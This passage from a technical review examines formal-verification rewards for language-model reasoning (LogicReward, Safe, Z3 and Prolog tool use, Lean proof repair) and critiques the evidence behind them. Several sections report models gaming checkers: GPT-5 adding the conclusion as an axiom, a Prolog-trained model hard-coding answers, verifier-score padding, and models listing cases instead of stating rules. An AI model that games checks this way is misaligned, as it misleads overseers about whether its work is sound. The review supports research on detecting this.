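There is better evidence that the prover contributes something. Removing logic validity from the score lowered Llama's average by 8.9 points, while removing premise validity lowered it by 4.7. Xu and colleagues also read 100 correct responses from each of several models and looked for invalid inferences, missing steps and unsupported assumptions. The model trained with LogicReward reasoned soundly 11 percentage points more often than untrained Qwen3-8B. They don't report the same check for models trained with the other rewards.

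### When Isabelle cannot parse the translation

Suppose the cited premises match exactly and the model gave the tokens of its conclusion an average probability of 0.9. The step's score then depends on the translation as follows:

| Isabelle's result | Logic validity | Step validity |
|---|---|---|
| Verifies the inference | 1 | 1 |
| Cannot parse the translation | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Parses it, but the inference fails | 0 | 0.5 |

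So a bad inference scores nearly twice as much if the translator garbles it. The fallback also brings back the problem the prover was meant to solve, because a language model can assign high confidence to a fluently written mistake.

When training uses stored data, translator failures only cause some examples to be chosen badly. In reinforcement learning on fresh rollouts, a policy could learn to phrase its weak steps in ways that make the translator fail.

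### Repaired arguments and manufactured premises

Many responses with correct answers failed Isabelle's check. Xu and colleagues examined 300 cases and found that some inferences were invalid, while others seemed valid but lacked an assumption. They therefore added a revision loop for two of the eight responses to each problem. A language model uses Isabelle's error messages to rewrite the assumptions of a failed step, and repeats this until the step passes or the loop reaches its limit.

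The average score rose from 0.47 to 0.60 after revision. This is only weak evidence that the reasoning improved, since the loop is designed to make Isabelle accept the step. The model can make any invalid argument valid by adding the assumption "if these premises are true, so is this conclusion".

One faulty argument in PRoSFI's experiments concluded, without a supporting premise, that a man facing adversity overcame the challenge. LogicReward's loop could add the premise "anyone who faces adversity and stays motivated or pursues goals overcomes the challenge", and the argument would pass. If the answer were also right, the argument would earn the full score, even though the method is supposed to discourage this kind of reasoning.

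An added assumption repairs an argument if a reader would accept it without knowing which conclusion it was needed for. "Every dad is a father" meets this standard because it follows from what the words mean, but the claim about adversity doesn't. Many assumptions fall between these two, and the right standard depends on the task. People labelled the e-SNLI pairs using ordinary knowledge, so a model needs it too. In FOLIO, an extra fact can produce a proof for a problem whose correct answer is "uncertain".

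Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, show what can happen when a proof fails for lack of an assumption. They had a model translate logic problems into Lean, then gave the translation back and told the model to prove the theorem without changing it. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 cases they analysed, 59 stated the conclusion as an axiom, 17 added common knowledge and 12 introduced a contradiction. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in only some runs, those runs averaged 2.06 proof attempts, compared with 1.31 for the others, which suggests that it usually added axioms after a proof had failed.

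One problem says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proper repair would add that those Olympics were held in Tokyo and connect winning in a place with winning at the event held there. GPT-5 instead added the conclusion as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "in the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion. Comparing the code before and after the proof reveals GPT-5's addition. This comparison doesn't reveal DeepSeek-R1's error, because the model changed nothing after translating, and the language model that judged the translations also missed it.

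These results don't show that models generally cheat in this way. When Kim and colleagues let the models translate and prove in a single pass, they found no systematic exploitation, and 77% of the wrong proofs in that setting rested on faithful translations. But no one had trained these models to earn a reward for passing proofs of this kind, so the experiment doesn't show how such training would change their behavior.

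They also used a test that would suit LogicReward's loop, asking the model to prove a statement in one run and its negation in another. If both attempts succeed, either the premises are contradictory or at least one translation is unfaithful. A solver could catch the crudest added assumptions with less computation by checking whether an assumption implies the conclusion without any of the premises. This check would miss an assumption of the form "if these premises, then this conclusion", which does use the premises.

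### How often translation changes the meaning

Even without added assumptions, a small change in translation can produce a different claim. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". The first is correct. The second is false because it allows the set to be empty, and a function on an empty set has no maximum. The third changes "there is an x such that for every y" to "for every y there is an x", which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements.

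Studies of mathematical translation report widely varying error rates:

- Human experts who checked a 100-example sample for Wu, Huang and colleagues, in *StepFun-Formalizer*, judged 35.7% of one specialised model's translations correct and 50.0% of another's.
- *ReForm* (2025) reports that people judged 86.1% of its 8-billion-parameter model's translations correct on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet.
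- A pilot study in *The Faithfulness Gap* found a change of meaning in 19% of translations of graduate-level analysis.

Feedback from the checker can hide errors as well as fix them. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate 227 university-level statements into Lean, with access to Lean's error messages, a search tool and draft translations. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but two language models that compared them with the original text accepted only 57.7% of the 227. Human reviewers examined the 67 well-formed translations that the models had rejected and confirmed real errors in 54.

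In one of these errors, the original statement is that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions but lacks the identity.

Across versions of the system with different tools, error messages from Lean raised the share of well-formed translations by 49.3 points, but the judges rejected nearly half of that gain. When the system had access to error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations from runs of one or two steps, but only 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24. Harder statements probably need more steps, so the repairs may not have caused all of this decline. Still, LogicReward's loop could have the same problem, because it also revises its formal input until a checker accepts it.

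Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed translations for 94.3% and 96.0% of the same statements without any tools. GPT-5.2, as judge, rejected 54 of these translations, but a review by two language models found real errors in only four. The review didn't cover the translations GPT-5.2 accepted, so the full error rate is unknown, but the results suggest that mistranslation of textbook mathematics has become much rarer.

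Everyday language is harder in one respect, because no library defines what "selfless" or "dedicated" means. Xu and colleagues report that soft unification increased the share of translations that Isabelle could parse and the share of inferences that passed, but neither figure measures whether the translations kept the original meaning.

### Ways to test a translation

A common check is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. *claimcheck* (2026), which surveys such methods, traces the idea to the finding that Codex, an early code model, translated Isabelle into English far more reliably than English into Isabelle.

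But *FormalRx* (2026) notes that the second translation can hide an error in the first. For example, the faulty version of the theorem about maxima, which allows an empty set, translates naturally back into the original sentence, "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum".

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds a third translation, from the new English text back into formulas. Z3 then checks whether the first and last formulas are equivalent, so no one has to judge whether two English sentences mean the same. If the formulas differ, a language model looks for the faulty translation and repairs it. In tests on 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules, those that failed the equivalence check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change of meaning by a separate measure. A mistranslated rule can still pass, because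 the same misreading can survive all three translations.

Comparing several independent translations can also expose errors. Wu and colleagues generate 16 translations of a problem, discard those that Lean rejects, group the rest by provable equivalence and choose one from the largest group. This method can't correct a misreading that most of the translations share. Disagreement between translations can also mean that the original is ambiguous, as *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found with requirements for medical devices. Rewording the input makes the translations more varied. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) found that translation quality changed even between rewordings with nearly the same meaning.

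Human review is the usual standard for these methods, but people make mistakes too. *ReForm* reports errors in 16.4% of the human-written formal statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet. *Fyan* (2026) rechecked 300 labelled translations under a strict rule that a formal statement must restate the text, except for conversions a reader can see at a glance. It changed 56 labels from "consistent" to "inconsistent" and none the other way, so part of the disagreement is about how literal a translation has to be. Reviewers also can't check every step of 48,000 responses, though they could check a sample to estimate the error rate.

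### Four verdicts from Safe

LogicReward gives the same score, 0, to a false inference, a valid inference that Isabelle couldn't prove, and a valid inference that the translator misrepresented. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) separates some of these cases when checking solutions written in ordinary language to mathematics problems. For each step, GPT-4o writes a Lean theorem that would justify the step, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 makes up to 16 attempts to prove it.

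The table shows the verdicts for 43,652 steps written by Llama 3.1. The last column gives the percentage of steps that came from solutions with the right final answer.

| Verdict | Share of steps | From correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No verification needed | 23.0% | 43.7% |
| Could not translate | 6.4% | 48.9% |
| Translated and proved | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Translated but not proved | 13.3% | 40.4% |

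A failed proof is only weak evidence of an error, since two in five steps with failed proofs belong to solutions that reached the right answer. A proof may fail because the prover needs more attempts. In a separate test on the translated steps, it proved 19,361 of 30,809 statements with one attempt each and 25,417 with 32 attempts each, so a single attempt would have missed about 6,000 provable statements.

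Mistranslation is another reason. GPT-4o-mini judged that 80.9% of the translations matched their steps well and 18.6% matched poorly. Even the prompt that Liu and colleagues published contains a mistranslation among its examples. In the original step, ax + 3 equals x − 5 at x = 2, so a = −3. The Lean version replaces x = 2 with x = 3, which would make a equal to −5/3, so the theorem is false although the step is correct.

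None of the four verdicts means that a step is wrong. To show that, the system would need a counterexample, such as those Z3 finds for PROOF-R1, or a proof of the negation, as AlphaProof attempts. Even then, it would have refuted only the formal statement, which might be a mistranslation of the original step.

Safe uses the verdicts to choose among five solutions, not to train the model. A small neural network, trained on solutions with known answers, learns how much weight to give each pattern of verdicts, so a failed proof doesn't automatically rule out a solution. On 500 competition problems with Llama 3.1, this network alone chose a correct solution 55.1% of the time. A learned reward model reached 58.1%, and combining the two gave 60.0%.

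Liu and colleagues suggest that Safe could also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, but checking each step takes about one translation and seven proof attempts on average. A trainer would also have to decide how to score a step that can't be translated. Scoring it as a failure penalises good reasoning that the translator can't handle and pushes the policy towards simpler wording. Leaving it out of the score avoids that penalty, but lets the policy avoid penalties for its weakest steps by making them hard to translate.

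## Calling a solver while the model is still reasoning

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write formal code in the middle of its reasoning and read the solver's output before it continues, so the output can change the rest of the argument. LogicReward and Safe instead check a response after the model has finished writing it.

### Prose, code and result

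Each round consists of a reasoning step in English, a short Python program that may call Z3, and the program's output. When the model finishes writing a program, generation pauses while software runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model then resumes writing.

Cao and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a puzzle about scores. Alice's score is higher than Bob's, Charlie's is lower than Alice's, and Diana's is higher than Charlie's. Who has the higher score, Bob or Diana? Reasoning only in English, a model concludes that Diana does. But the premises allow several rankings, including these two (from highest to lowest):

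- Alice, Diana, Bob, Charlie
- Alice, Bob, Diana, Charlie

Diana beats Bob in the first and loses to him in the second, so the premises don't settle the question. As with the "uncertain" logic problems, a solver needs two queries to establish this, and *Sequent-Prover* trains models to run both:

| Premises with the claim | Premises with its negation | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| sat | unsat | True |
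| unsat | sat | False |
| sat | sat | Open |
| unsat | unsat | None, because the premises contradict each other |

For the claim that Diana beats Bob, both queries return sat. A model that ran only one of them could easily misread the result. One *Sequent-Prover* example asks whether Tom will rent a flat. He will rent only if the deposit is below $1,500, and it is at least $2,000. The untrained model tested the negation, got sat and answered "uncertain". The trained model also tested the claim, got unsat and correctly answered "false".

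### How many steps are wrong

Cao and colleagues report that formal checking disproved 39.3% of the steps in reasoning chains with right answers and 52.4% in chains with wrong ones. They take this as evidence that models often reach right answers by unsound reasoning. However, they don't explain which model wrote the chains, which problems it was solving, how many steps they checked or how they translated them.

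Translation errors could account for much of the total. Suppose the checker catches every faulty step but also rejects a share *m* of the valid ones because of mistranslation. If *w* is the true share of faulty steps, then

share disproved = w + (1 − w) × m

Solving for *w* gives these estimates:

| Valid steps rejected by mistake | Faulty steps, right answers | Faulty steps, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
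| 0% | 39.3% | 52.4% |
| 10% | 32.6% | 47.1% |
| 20% | 24.1% | 40.5% |
| 30% | 13.3% | 32.0% |

In the Safe experiments, a language model judged 18.6% of the step translations to be poor matches. If Cao and colleagues' translator was about as good, and every poor match made a valid step fail, roughly a quarter of the steps in chains with right answers would still be faulty. A worse translator could explain the whole 39.3%. The 13-point gap between chains with right and wrong answers is more convincing, though problems that are hard to solve may also be hard to translate.

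A faulty program can also produce a verdict of "disproved". One test question was to find the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The answer is 27, which is 8 + 9 + 10. The model proposed 81 and wrote a program that used Z3 to check whether 3 × 27³ could equal (3k)³, which is unrelated to the question. The program printed "DISPROVED", and the model then wrote that the check had confirmed 81. Although 81 is wrong, the program would have printed the same verdict for any answer the model proposed.

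Cao and colleagues also report that the share of satisfiable steps rose from 14.7% to 17.0% between steps 20 and 60 of reinforcement learning, and they describe these steps as proven correct. But "satisfiable" means only that a set of formulas is consistent. In their economics example, the model uses Z3 to prove that demand becomes more elastic higher up a straight demand curve. Z3 searches for a counterexample and returns unsat, meaning none exists, so a count of satisfiable results would miss this proof.

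### Two training stages

The supervised stage teaches the model to alternate between prose and code. DeepSeek-R1 first wrote reasoning chains for problems in mathematics, logic and other subjects, and Cao and colleagues kept those that reached the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then divided each chain into logical units, wrote a program for each unit and predicted its output. If the actual output differed from the prediction only in details such as capitalisation or rounding, a language model rewrote the prose to match the actual output. The researchers rejected examples with larger mismatches, which left 14,117 for training.

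Running the programs catches coding errors but can miss a misreading of the step, because Claude wrote both the program and the predicted output.

The second stage uses GRPO on 3,525 problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved less than half the time. The policy writes eight responses to each problem and can run programs as it writes. A well-formed response with at most three program calls earns

reward = 1 − 0.005 × (undefined tags, up to 200) + answer score

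where the answer score is −3 for a wrong answer and, for a right one,

3 − 0.04 × (difference in length from the reference answer, up to 10)

With no undefined tags, a right answer therefore earns between 3.6 and 4, and a wrong one earns −2. Responses with no extractable answer, or with four to six calls, get a lower fixed score, which the appendix gives as −6. Responses that repeat endlessly, time out or make more than six calls get the lowest score, given as −8. However, the weights listed in the appendix would make these two scores −4 and −6. The formula also subtracts 0.5 for each call beyond three, but this never takes effect in the published pseudocode because those responses have already received a fixed score.

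### A verdict without a reward

None of these terms depends on what the solver returned. If Z3 refutes three steps and the model still gives the right answer, the response can earn as much as one in which all three steps passed. A model that ignores a correct refutation, as in the case of 81, loses reward only for its wrong answer. A response that never calls a program can also earn full marks, and the average number of calls fell from 2.3 to 1.9 in the first 40 training steps. (The same freedom matters when the callable tool is Prolog, a logic programming language.)

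According to the abstract, the method "actively penalizes intermediate fallacies", but the reward does this only indirectly. If a refutation leads the model to correct a mistake and reach the right answer, GRPO reinforces the whole response, including the refuted step. An appendix mentions "the absence of dense reward signals", which describes the reward formula more accurately.

The final system doesn't require a check at every step either. An earlier version required each logical unit to be proved or disproved, and the model began using Z3 to confirm sums instead of calculating them. Cao and colleagues attribute mistakes like the one about 81 to this rule. When they let the model calculate directly and choose which steps to check, its mathematics scores rose substantially.

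### What the benchmarks measure

The table compares the 7-billion-parameter model with two competitors. RLPR reasons without tools, while SimpleTIR runs Python programs, mostly to calculate answers. All figures are percentages.

| Test | RLPR | SimpleTIR | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| KOR-Bench (logic) | 42.2 | 37.0 | 51.0 |
| BBH (logic) | 66.2 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| MATH-500 | 77.2 | 82.6 | 78.6 |
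| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.2 | 41.0 | 20.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 37.9 | 22.7 | 35.4 |
| TheoremQA | 44.3 | 51.1 | 55.7 |
| Average | 47.0 | 49.4 | 51.9 |

The advertised 10.4% gain is a relative improvement over RLPR, equal to 4.9 percentage points. The model leads SimpleTIR by 2.5 points overall but is far behind it on AIME. The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 58.6%, compared with 51.3% for the best competitor, but none of the other models in that comparison use tools.

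Cao and colleagues also trained versions without some of the parts:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Supervised, English only | 36.3% |
| Supervised and reinforcement learning, English only | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only, with code | 42.7% |
| Supervised, with code | 49.8% |
| Supervised and reinforcement learning, with code | 51.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from the supervised examples, and reinforcement learning adds 2.1 points. The English-only versions are a weak comparison, because supervised training on English lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 60.2% to 56.6%.

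The experiments also don't separate checking an inference from calculating an answer. The trained model made 62.5% of its package calls to symbolic and logic packages, compared with 42.5% for SimpleTIR, but this category includes SymPy, which does algebra, as well as Z3. A useful test would let the model run calculations as usual but withhold the solver's verdicts on its logical steps.

### Keeping the solver's words out of the update

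A response that includes solver output contains tokens the policy didn't generate. Ordinary GRPO would apply the response's advantage to them anyway. If the response succeeded, the update would make the model more likely to guess the solver's output instead of waiting for it. The problem is worse when the policy gave the output a low probability, because those tokens tend to produce large, erratic updates.

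Trainers avoid this by masking the feedback:

weight of a token in the update = advantage × mask

The mask is 1 for tokens from the model and 0 for tokens from the checker. If a 400-token response includes 20 tokens of Z3 output, only the other 380 contribute to the update. The model still reads the 20 masked tokens, so it can learn how to respond to the checker's output without being trained to generate it.

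Ji and colleagues mask Lean's messages in the loss during both supervised training and reinforcement learning. They say this keeps reinforcement learning stable. *Sequent-Prover* also masks Z3's output. The supervised objective that Cao and colleagues published, however, includes a term for predicting the program's output.

### Repairing proofs with Lean's errors

Ji and colleagues' prover, Leanabell-Prover-V2, writes a complete Lean proof, reads any error messages and tries again. In one example, it must prove that an irrational number times a nonzero rational number y is irrational. Its first attempt converts the fact that y isn't zero into a statement about real numbers, then passes it to a lemma that expects the original statement about rationals. Lean reports the mismatch. The second attempt uses the original statement, and the proof passes.

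The model first learned this pattern from about 7,000 examples. Some were failed proofs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had repaired and Lean had rechecked. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model based on whether Lean accepted its proof, whereas Cao and colleagues' method does not use the checker's verdict in the reward. Errors that the model later repaired carried no separate penalty.

Ji and colleagues started from two existing provers. With 128 samples per problem, the score on miniF2F rose from 67.2% to 70.4% for Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B and from 76.2% to 78.2% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The results with 32 samples show where the gains come from:

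| Version | Kimina | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1% | 75.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without feedback | 65.5% | 75.6% |
| With feedback, first proof only | 64.7% | 75.4% |
| With feedback, one repair | 68.4% | 76.6% |
| With feedback, three repairs | 69.2% | 76.6% |

Training with feedback didn't improve the model's first attempt at a proof any more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Its advantage appears only when the model can read Lean's errors at test time and repair its proof. Allowing one repair can double the number of attempts per problem, so the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning isn't quite fair. But repairs seem to use the extra attempts efficiently. With at most 64 attempts per problem, the trained Kimina model beat the 67.2% that the original model reached with 128.

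### Learning from successful solver sessions

*Sequent-Prover* also teaches a model to repair its formal code, but it does so without reinforcement learning on fresh rollouts. A teacher model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, attempted mainly logic problems with access to Z3, usually three times each. Its records of reasoning, programs and solver results fall into three groups:

- 10,785 "gold" records have a right answer and a meaningful program that obtained a verdict from Z3.
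- 464 "silver" records have a right answer but weak formal support.
- 2,995 "rejected" records have a wrong answer, an unfinished attempt or another serious fault.

The student model first imitates the gold records. DPO then trains it to prefer a gold record to a silver or rejected one for the same problem, so it can learn to avoid responses that reach the right answer without using the solver properly. Cao and colleagues' reward does not distinguish between right answers with and without proper use of the solver.

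The tests covered 7,254 problems from 37 collections, with four attempts at each. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, went from 85.6% correct attempts to 97.0%. The share of problems it solved on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. The largest, with 27 billion, was already at 99.1% and reached 99.5%.

Further runs tested the small model on five harder sets of problems. After learning to imitate the full records, the model solved 40.9% of the problems on all four attempts, compared with 12.6% when it learned only from the final answers. Preference training raised the figure to 43.9%, but more imitation training with the same amount of computation gave 44.0%.

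To count as meaningful, a program must do more than state a trivial formula, and it must mention at least a quarter of the problem's content words. Training without these two requirements lowered the all-four score only from 40.9% to 40.3%. Counting words also can't establish that a translation is faithful. In one problem, the premises imply that an animal called Rockie is a rabbit or a squirrel, and the question is whether Rockie is a turtle. The expected answer is "uncertain", because the premises don't include the assumption that rabbits and squirrels aren't turtles. The untrained model added that assumption and answered "false".

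### The cost of waiting

Cao and colleagues estimate that calling a solver during generation made reinforcement learning take roughly twice as long as it did for General-Reasoner, a model without tools. Training PROOF-R1, which checks steps after generation, took only about 3% longer than GRPO without step checks. The gap is large, though the two projects also differ in other ways.

A trainer usually needs a complete batch of rollouts before it can update the model, so a few slow solver calls can hold up the whole batch. Suppose a call can run for up to 30 seconds, the limit in *Sequent-Prover*, and one rollout in a hundred reaches that limit. A batch of 1,024 rollouts would then almost certainly include at least one 30-second call. Each solver call also adds to the text that the model has to process.

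*Sequent-Prover* collects its solver sessions in advance so that these delays don't slow the training updates, but the trained model still calls Z3 whenever it solves a problem. Training reduced the small model's average number of calls per attempt from 4.10 to 2.52, and its average token use from about 19,000 to 12,700. This was partly because fewer of its programs failed, with the share of calls ending in an error falling from 41.3% to 19.0%.

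## Prolog for word problems: satisfying the reward while reasoning outside it

Cao and colleagues' reward depends on the final answer, so a model can earn full reward without any useful help from the solver. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) measured how much a model would do this. They trained a small model to solve arithmetic word problems by writing programs in Prolog, a language researchers have also used to encode statutes. The most accurate version reasoned mostly in English and used Prolog to state the result.

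### Two programs for one problem

A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, and a user runs it by posing a query. A rule has the form `conclusion :- conditions`, where `:-` means "if". Names that start with a capital letter are variables, and Prolog looks for values that make the query true. Mellgren and colleagues wanted programs that put arithmetic inside curly braces, which pass it to a library that solves equations.

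One problem in their logs concerns Louise, who needs 60 cakes. She has already baked half of them. Today she bakes half of the rest, and tomorrow she will bake a third of what is then left. How many cakes will remain? As facts and rules, the problem could look like this:

```
needed(60).
left_this_morning(L) :- needed(N), {L = N - N/2}.
left_tonight(L) :- left_this_morning(M), {L = M - M/2}.
solve(L) :- left_tonight(T), {L = T - T/3}.
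```

In the query `solve(X)`, `X` is the number of cakes left. Prolog works backwards from the query, because `solve` depends on tonight's number, which depends on this morning's, which depends on the fact about 60 cakes. It then calculates 30, 15 and 10.

The trained model instead worked through the problem in seven numbered steps of correct English, arrived at 10, and wrote this program:

```
solve(C) :- C = 10.
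```

Both programs return 10. If Louise needed 120 cakes, changing one number in the longer program would give the new answer, 20, but the one-line program encodes nothing from the problem.

### Four prompts and three sets of rewards

Mellgren and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic questions for which earlier researchers had written Prolog solutions. Mellgren and colleagues ran those solutions and found 15 disagreements with the answer key among 7,473 problems, 14 of them due to errors in the key. They then trained the model with GRPO on 1,750 problems and used 375 others for validation.

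They compared four prompts:

- Base asks for short reasoning and a program.
- Struct asks for numbered reasoning steps and a program that defines intermediate values "if needed".
- Declare requires a named fact for every number in the problem.
- Reflect is like Struct but also tells the model to review its reasoning before writing the program.

They also compared three sets of rewards. The simplest gives a program 2 points for returning the right number, 1 for returning a wrong number and 0.5 for running without returning a number. It gives up to 2.5 more points for format and typical Prolog syntax. A second set, the similarity rewards, adds a score for resembling the reference program. The third, the structure rewards, also includes a score for the program's structure, with an 80% deduction if `solve` contains the answer as a literal number. This third set shifts weight from form to correctness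 as training proceeds.

To measure the outcome, Mellgren and colleagues call a program structurally valid if it defines at least one predicate (a named fact or rule) besides `solve` and contains at least one constraint in curly braces. The cake rules pass this test, but the one-line program fails.

### Accuracy and structure

The table shows accuracy followed by structural validity on the validation problems. The model had up to 20 tries at each problem and stopped at the first program that returned a number, whether or not it was correct.

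| Prompt | Simplest rewards | Similarity rewards | Structure rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 85.33% / 0.27% | 84.53% / 0.27% | 82.93% / 0.00% |
| Struct | 89.87% / 1.60% | 84.53% / 3.20% | 83.73% / 89.60% |
| Declare | 66.93% / 94.67% | 73.60% / 92.53% | 62.40% / 90.40% |
| Reflect | 88.53% / 1.33% | 88.27% / 0.27% | 87.73% / 91.47% |

The best accuracy, 89.87%, came with the simplest rewards, and fewer than one in fifty of that model's programs were structurally valid.

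Under the Declare prompt, the structure rewards did not help, presumably because the prompt already demanded named facts. In Mellgren and colleagues' results table, validity with these rewards is 42.40% with a single try and 90.40% with up to 20, compared with 49.60% and 94.67% with the simplest rewards. Their text credits the structure rewards with the increase from 49.60% to 94.67%, but in the table that increase comes from allowing more tries. Extra tries help because most failed attempts contain no program that the software can extract.

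The structure rewards raised validity from under 2% to about 90% under Struct and Reflect, but accuracy fell by 6.1 points under Struct. Mellgren and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and auditability, meaning how easily a person can check the reasoning that produced an answer.

The size of the trade-off is less clear than its existence. Under Struct, most of the accuracy loss, 5.3 points, came with the similarity rewards, which barely improved structure. Switching from similarity to structure rewards lowered accuracy by another 0.8 points, or three problems out of 375, and raised validity by 86 points. Under Reflect, the model also solved only three fewer problems with the structure rewards than with the simplest ones. With a single try, however, accuracy under Struct fell from 85.33% to 64.27%, so the structured programs failed much more often on the first attempt.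 Each result appears to come from one training run, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

The Declare prompt requires the model to write every quantity as a fact, which gives a small model more places to make a mistake. In the two Declare runs that Mellgren and colleagues examined for errors, the model needed an average of 2.4 and 3.0 tries per problem and still got 31% and 36% of the problems wrong. The most accurate Struct run averaged 1.08 tries and got 10% wrong. Some of the Declare programs left a variable without a value because their constraints did not determine it.

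Supervised training on the reference programs produced more structurally valid programs but fewer correct answers than GRPO with the simplest rewards. With a single try under Struct, 64.27% of the supervised model's programs were structurally valid and 21.60% of its answers were correct, compared with 1.07% and 85.33% for the GRPO model.

Mellgren and colleagues also report that their model did about as well as some 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. This score isn't evidence that the model reasoned in Prolog, because the prompt told it to set X to the number of its chosen option. They acknowledge that the test mainly measures whether the model can write well-formed Prolog.

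### Whether this is reward hacking

Mellgren and colleagues wanted the model to reason in Prolog and get the right answer, but their simplest rewards checked little beyond the answer and the format. The model could therefore get the full correctness reward by reasoning in English and copying the result into a program. They call this reward hacking because it satisfies the reward but defeats the purpose of using Prolog.

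GRPO can favour the shortcut even though no term in the reward penalises structured programs. Suppose the model writes four programs for a problem. Two state the answer directly, and both are right. The other two use facts and rules; one is right, and the other leaves a variable without a value. The correctness scores are 2, 2, 2 and 0.5, which give each right program an advantage of +0.58 and the failed one −1.73. The direct programs therefore average +0.58 and the structured ones −0.58, so the update moves the model away from structure.

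The prompts weaken the case that the model was gaming the reward, though. The template in the Base prompt ends with `X = final numeric answer`, which is the same shortcut. This may explain why the structure rewards had no effect on validity under that prompt. When the model could call Prolog while writing, it responded to failed programs after receiving a message that told it to recalculate and showed the same kind of template. In one log, the model wrote a set of rules that did not run, then replaced them with a single formula. A person given these instructions might well conclude that the program was only there to report a number.

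Mellgren and colleagues also don't report a structural score for the model before training, so readers can't tell whether GRPO created the habit, strengthened it or left it unchanged.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a wider dispute on this point. One side holds that reinforcement learning is robust to a checker's wrong acceptances and that any hacking comes from the base model. The other holds that training amplifies hacking, even when only a trace of it was present at the start. The outcome may depend partly on how many problems a shortcut works on. The policy can learn little from a wrong acceptance that depends on a quirk of one problem, but writing the answer as a constant works on every problem in GSM8K, so every batch can reinforce it.

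### What the structure score can and cannot detect

The structure score counts parts. Each predicate besides `solve` earns 0.25, up to 0.75, and each constraint earns 0.30, up to 0.90. Applied to four kinds of program, it gives the following results:

| Program | Predicates | Constraints | Structure score | Structurally valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cake rules | 3 | 3 | 1.65 | Yes |
| `solve(C) :- C = 10.` | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
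| `answer(10).` and `solve(X) :- answer(Y), {X = Y}.` | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | Yes |
| All the arithmetic in one constraint | 0 | 1 | 0.30 at most | No |

The third program does no more reasoning than the second. It moves the constant out of `solve`, where literal numbers are penalized, and into a named fact. Adding two more facts and two more constraints that don't affect the answer would raise its score to the maximum of 1.65. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) calls this kind of padding folklore, meaning a well-known way to game a reward.

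Mellgren and colleagues do not report that their models learned to pad their programs, and their published examples with the desired structure contain real arithmetic. But their measure could not have detected padding. The rise to 90% is therefore evidence that the programs came to include the required parts, and only indirect evidence that the reasoning moved into Prolog.

The measure also misses real use of Prolog, as the last row shows. One problem asks how many of Michael's 36 pets are bunnies if 25% are dogs and 50% are cats. The model wrote `{X = 36 - (0.25*36 + 0.50*36)}` inside `solve`, and Prolog calculated 9. A reader can easily check that formula, but the program fails the structural test because it defines no separate predicate. Some of the programs behind the 1.60% figure may therefore have used Prolog more than the figure suggests.

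Even when a program passes, the model may have done the reasoning in English before writing it. Another problem asks how much Walter sets aside for schooling if he saves three quarters of a week's pay. Under the Declare prompt, the model first worked out in English that he earns $20 a day and $100 a week. It then wrote facts for his days, hours and wage, and a constraint that repeats the whole calculation. It also wrote `working_days(Walter, 5)` with a capital W, which makes Walter a variable, so the fact states that everyone works five days. The answer is still right because the problem mentions nobody else. A checker that counts predicates cannot detect this mistake.

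A better test would change a number and run the program again. A program that uses the cake rules gives 20 for 120 cakes, while one that stores the answer as a constant still gives 10, however many unused facts it contains. GSM8K suits this test because the reference programs can supply the new answers. The trainer would still have to match each number in the model's program to the same number in the reference, which is harder when the model chooses its own names.

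### How trained models have satisfied other checkers

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar shortcut in problems that ask for a general rule. Given descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains, a model has to find a pattern such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, often listed the direction of each train instead. The checker tested only whether the output classified the given trains correctly, so it accepted these lists. Helff and colleagues did not see this shortcut in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which had no such training. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison only suggests that the training caused the shortcut. To detect it, they recheck each output on a logically equivalent task, where a general rule should still work but a list of individual trains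 should fail.

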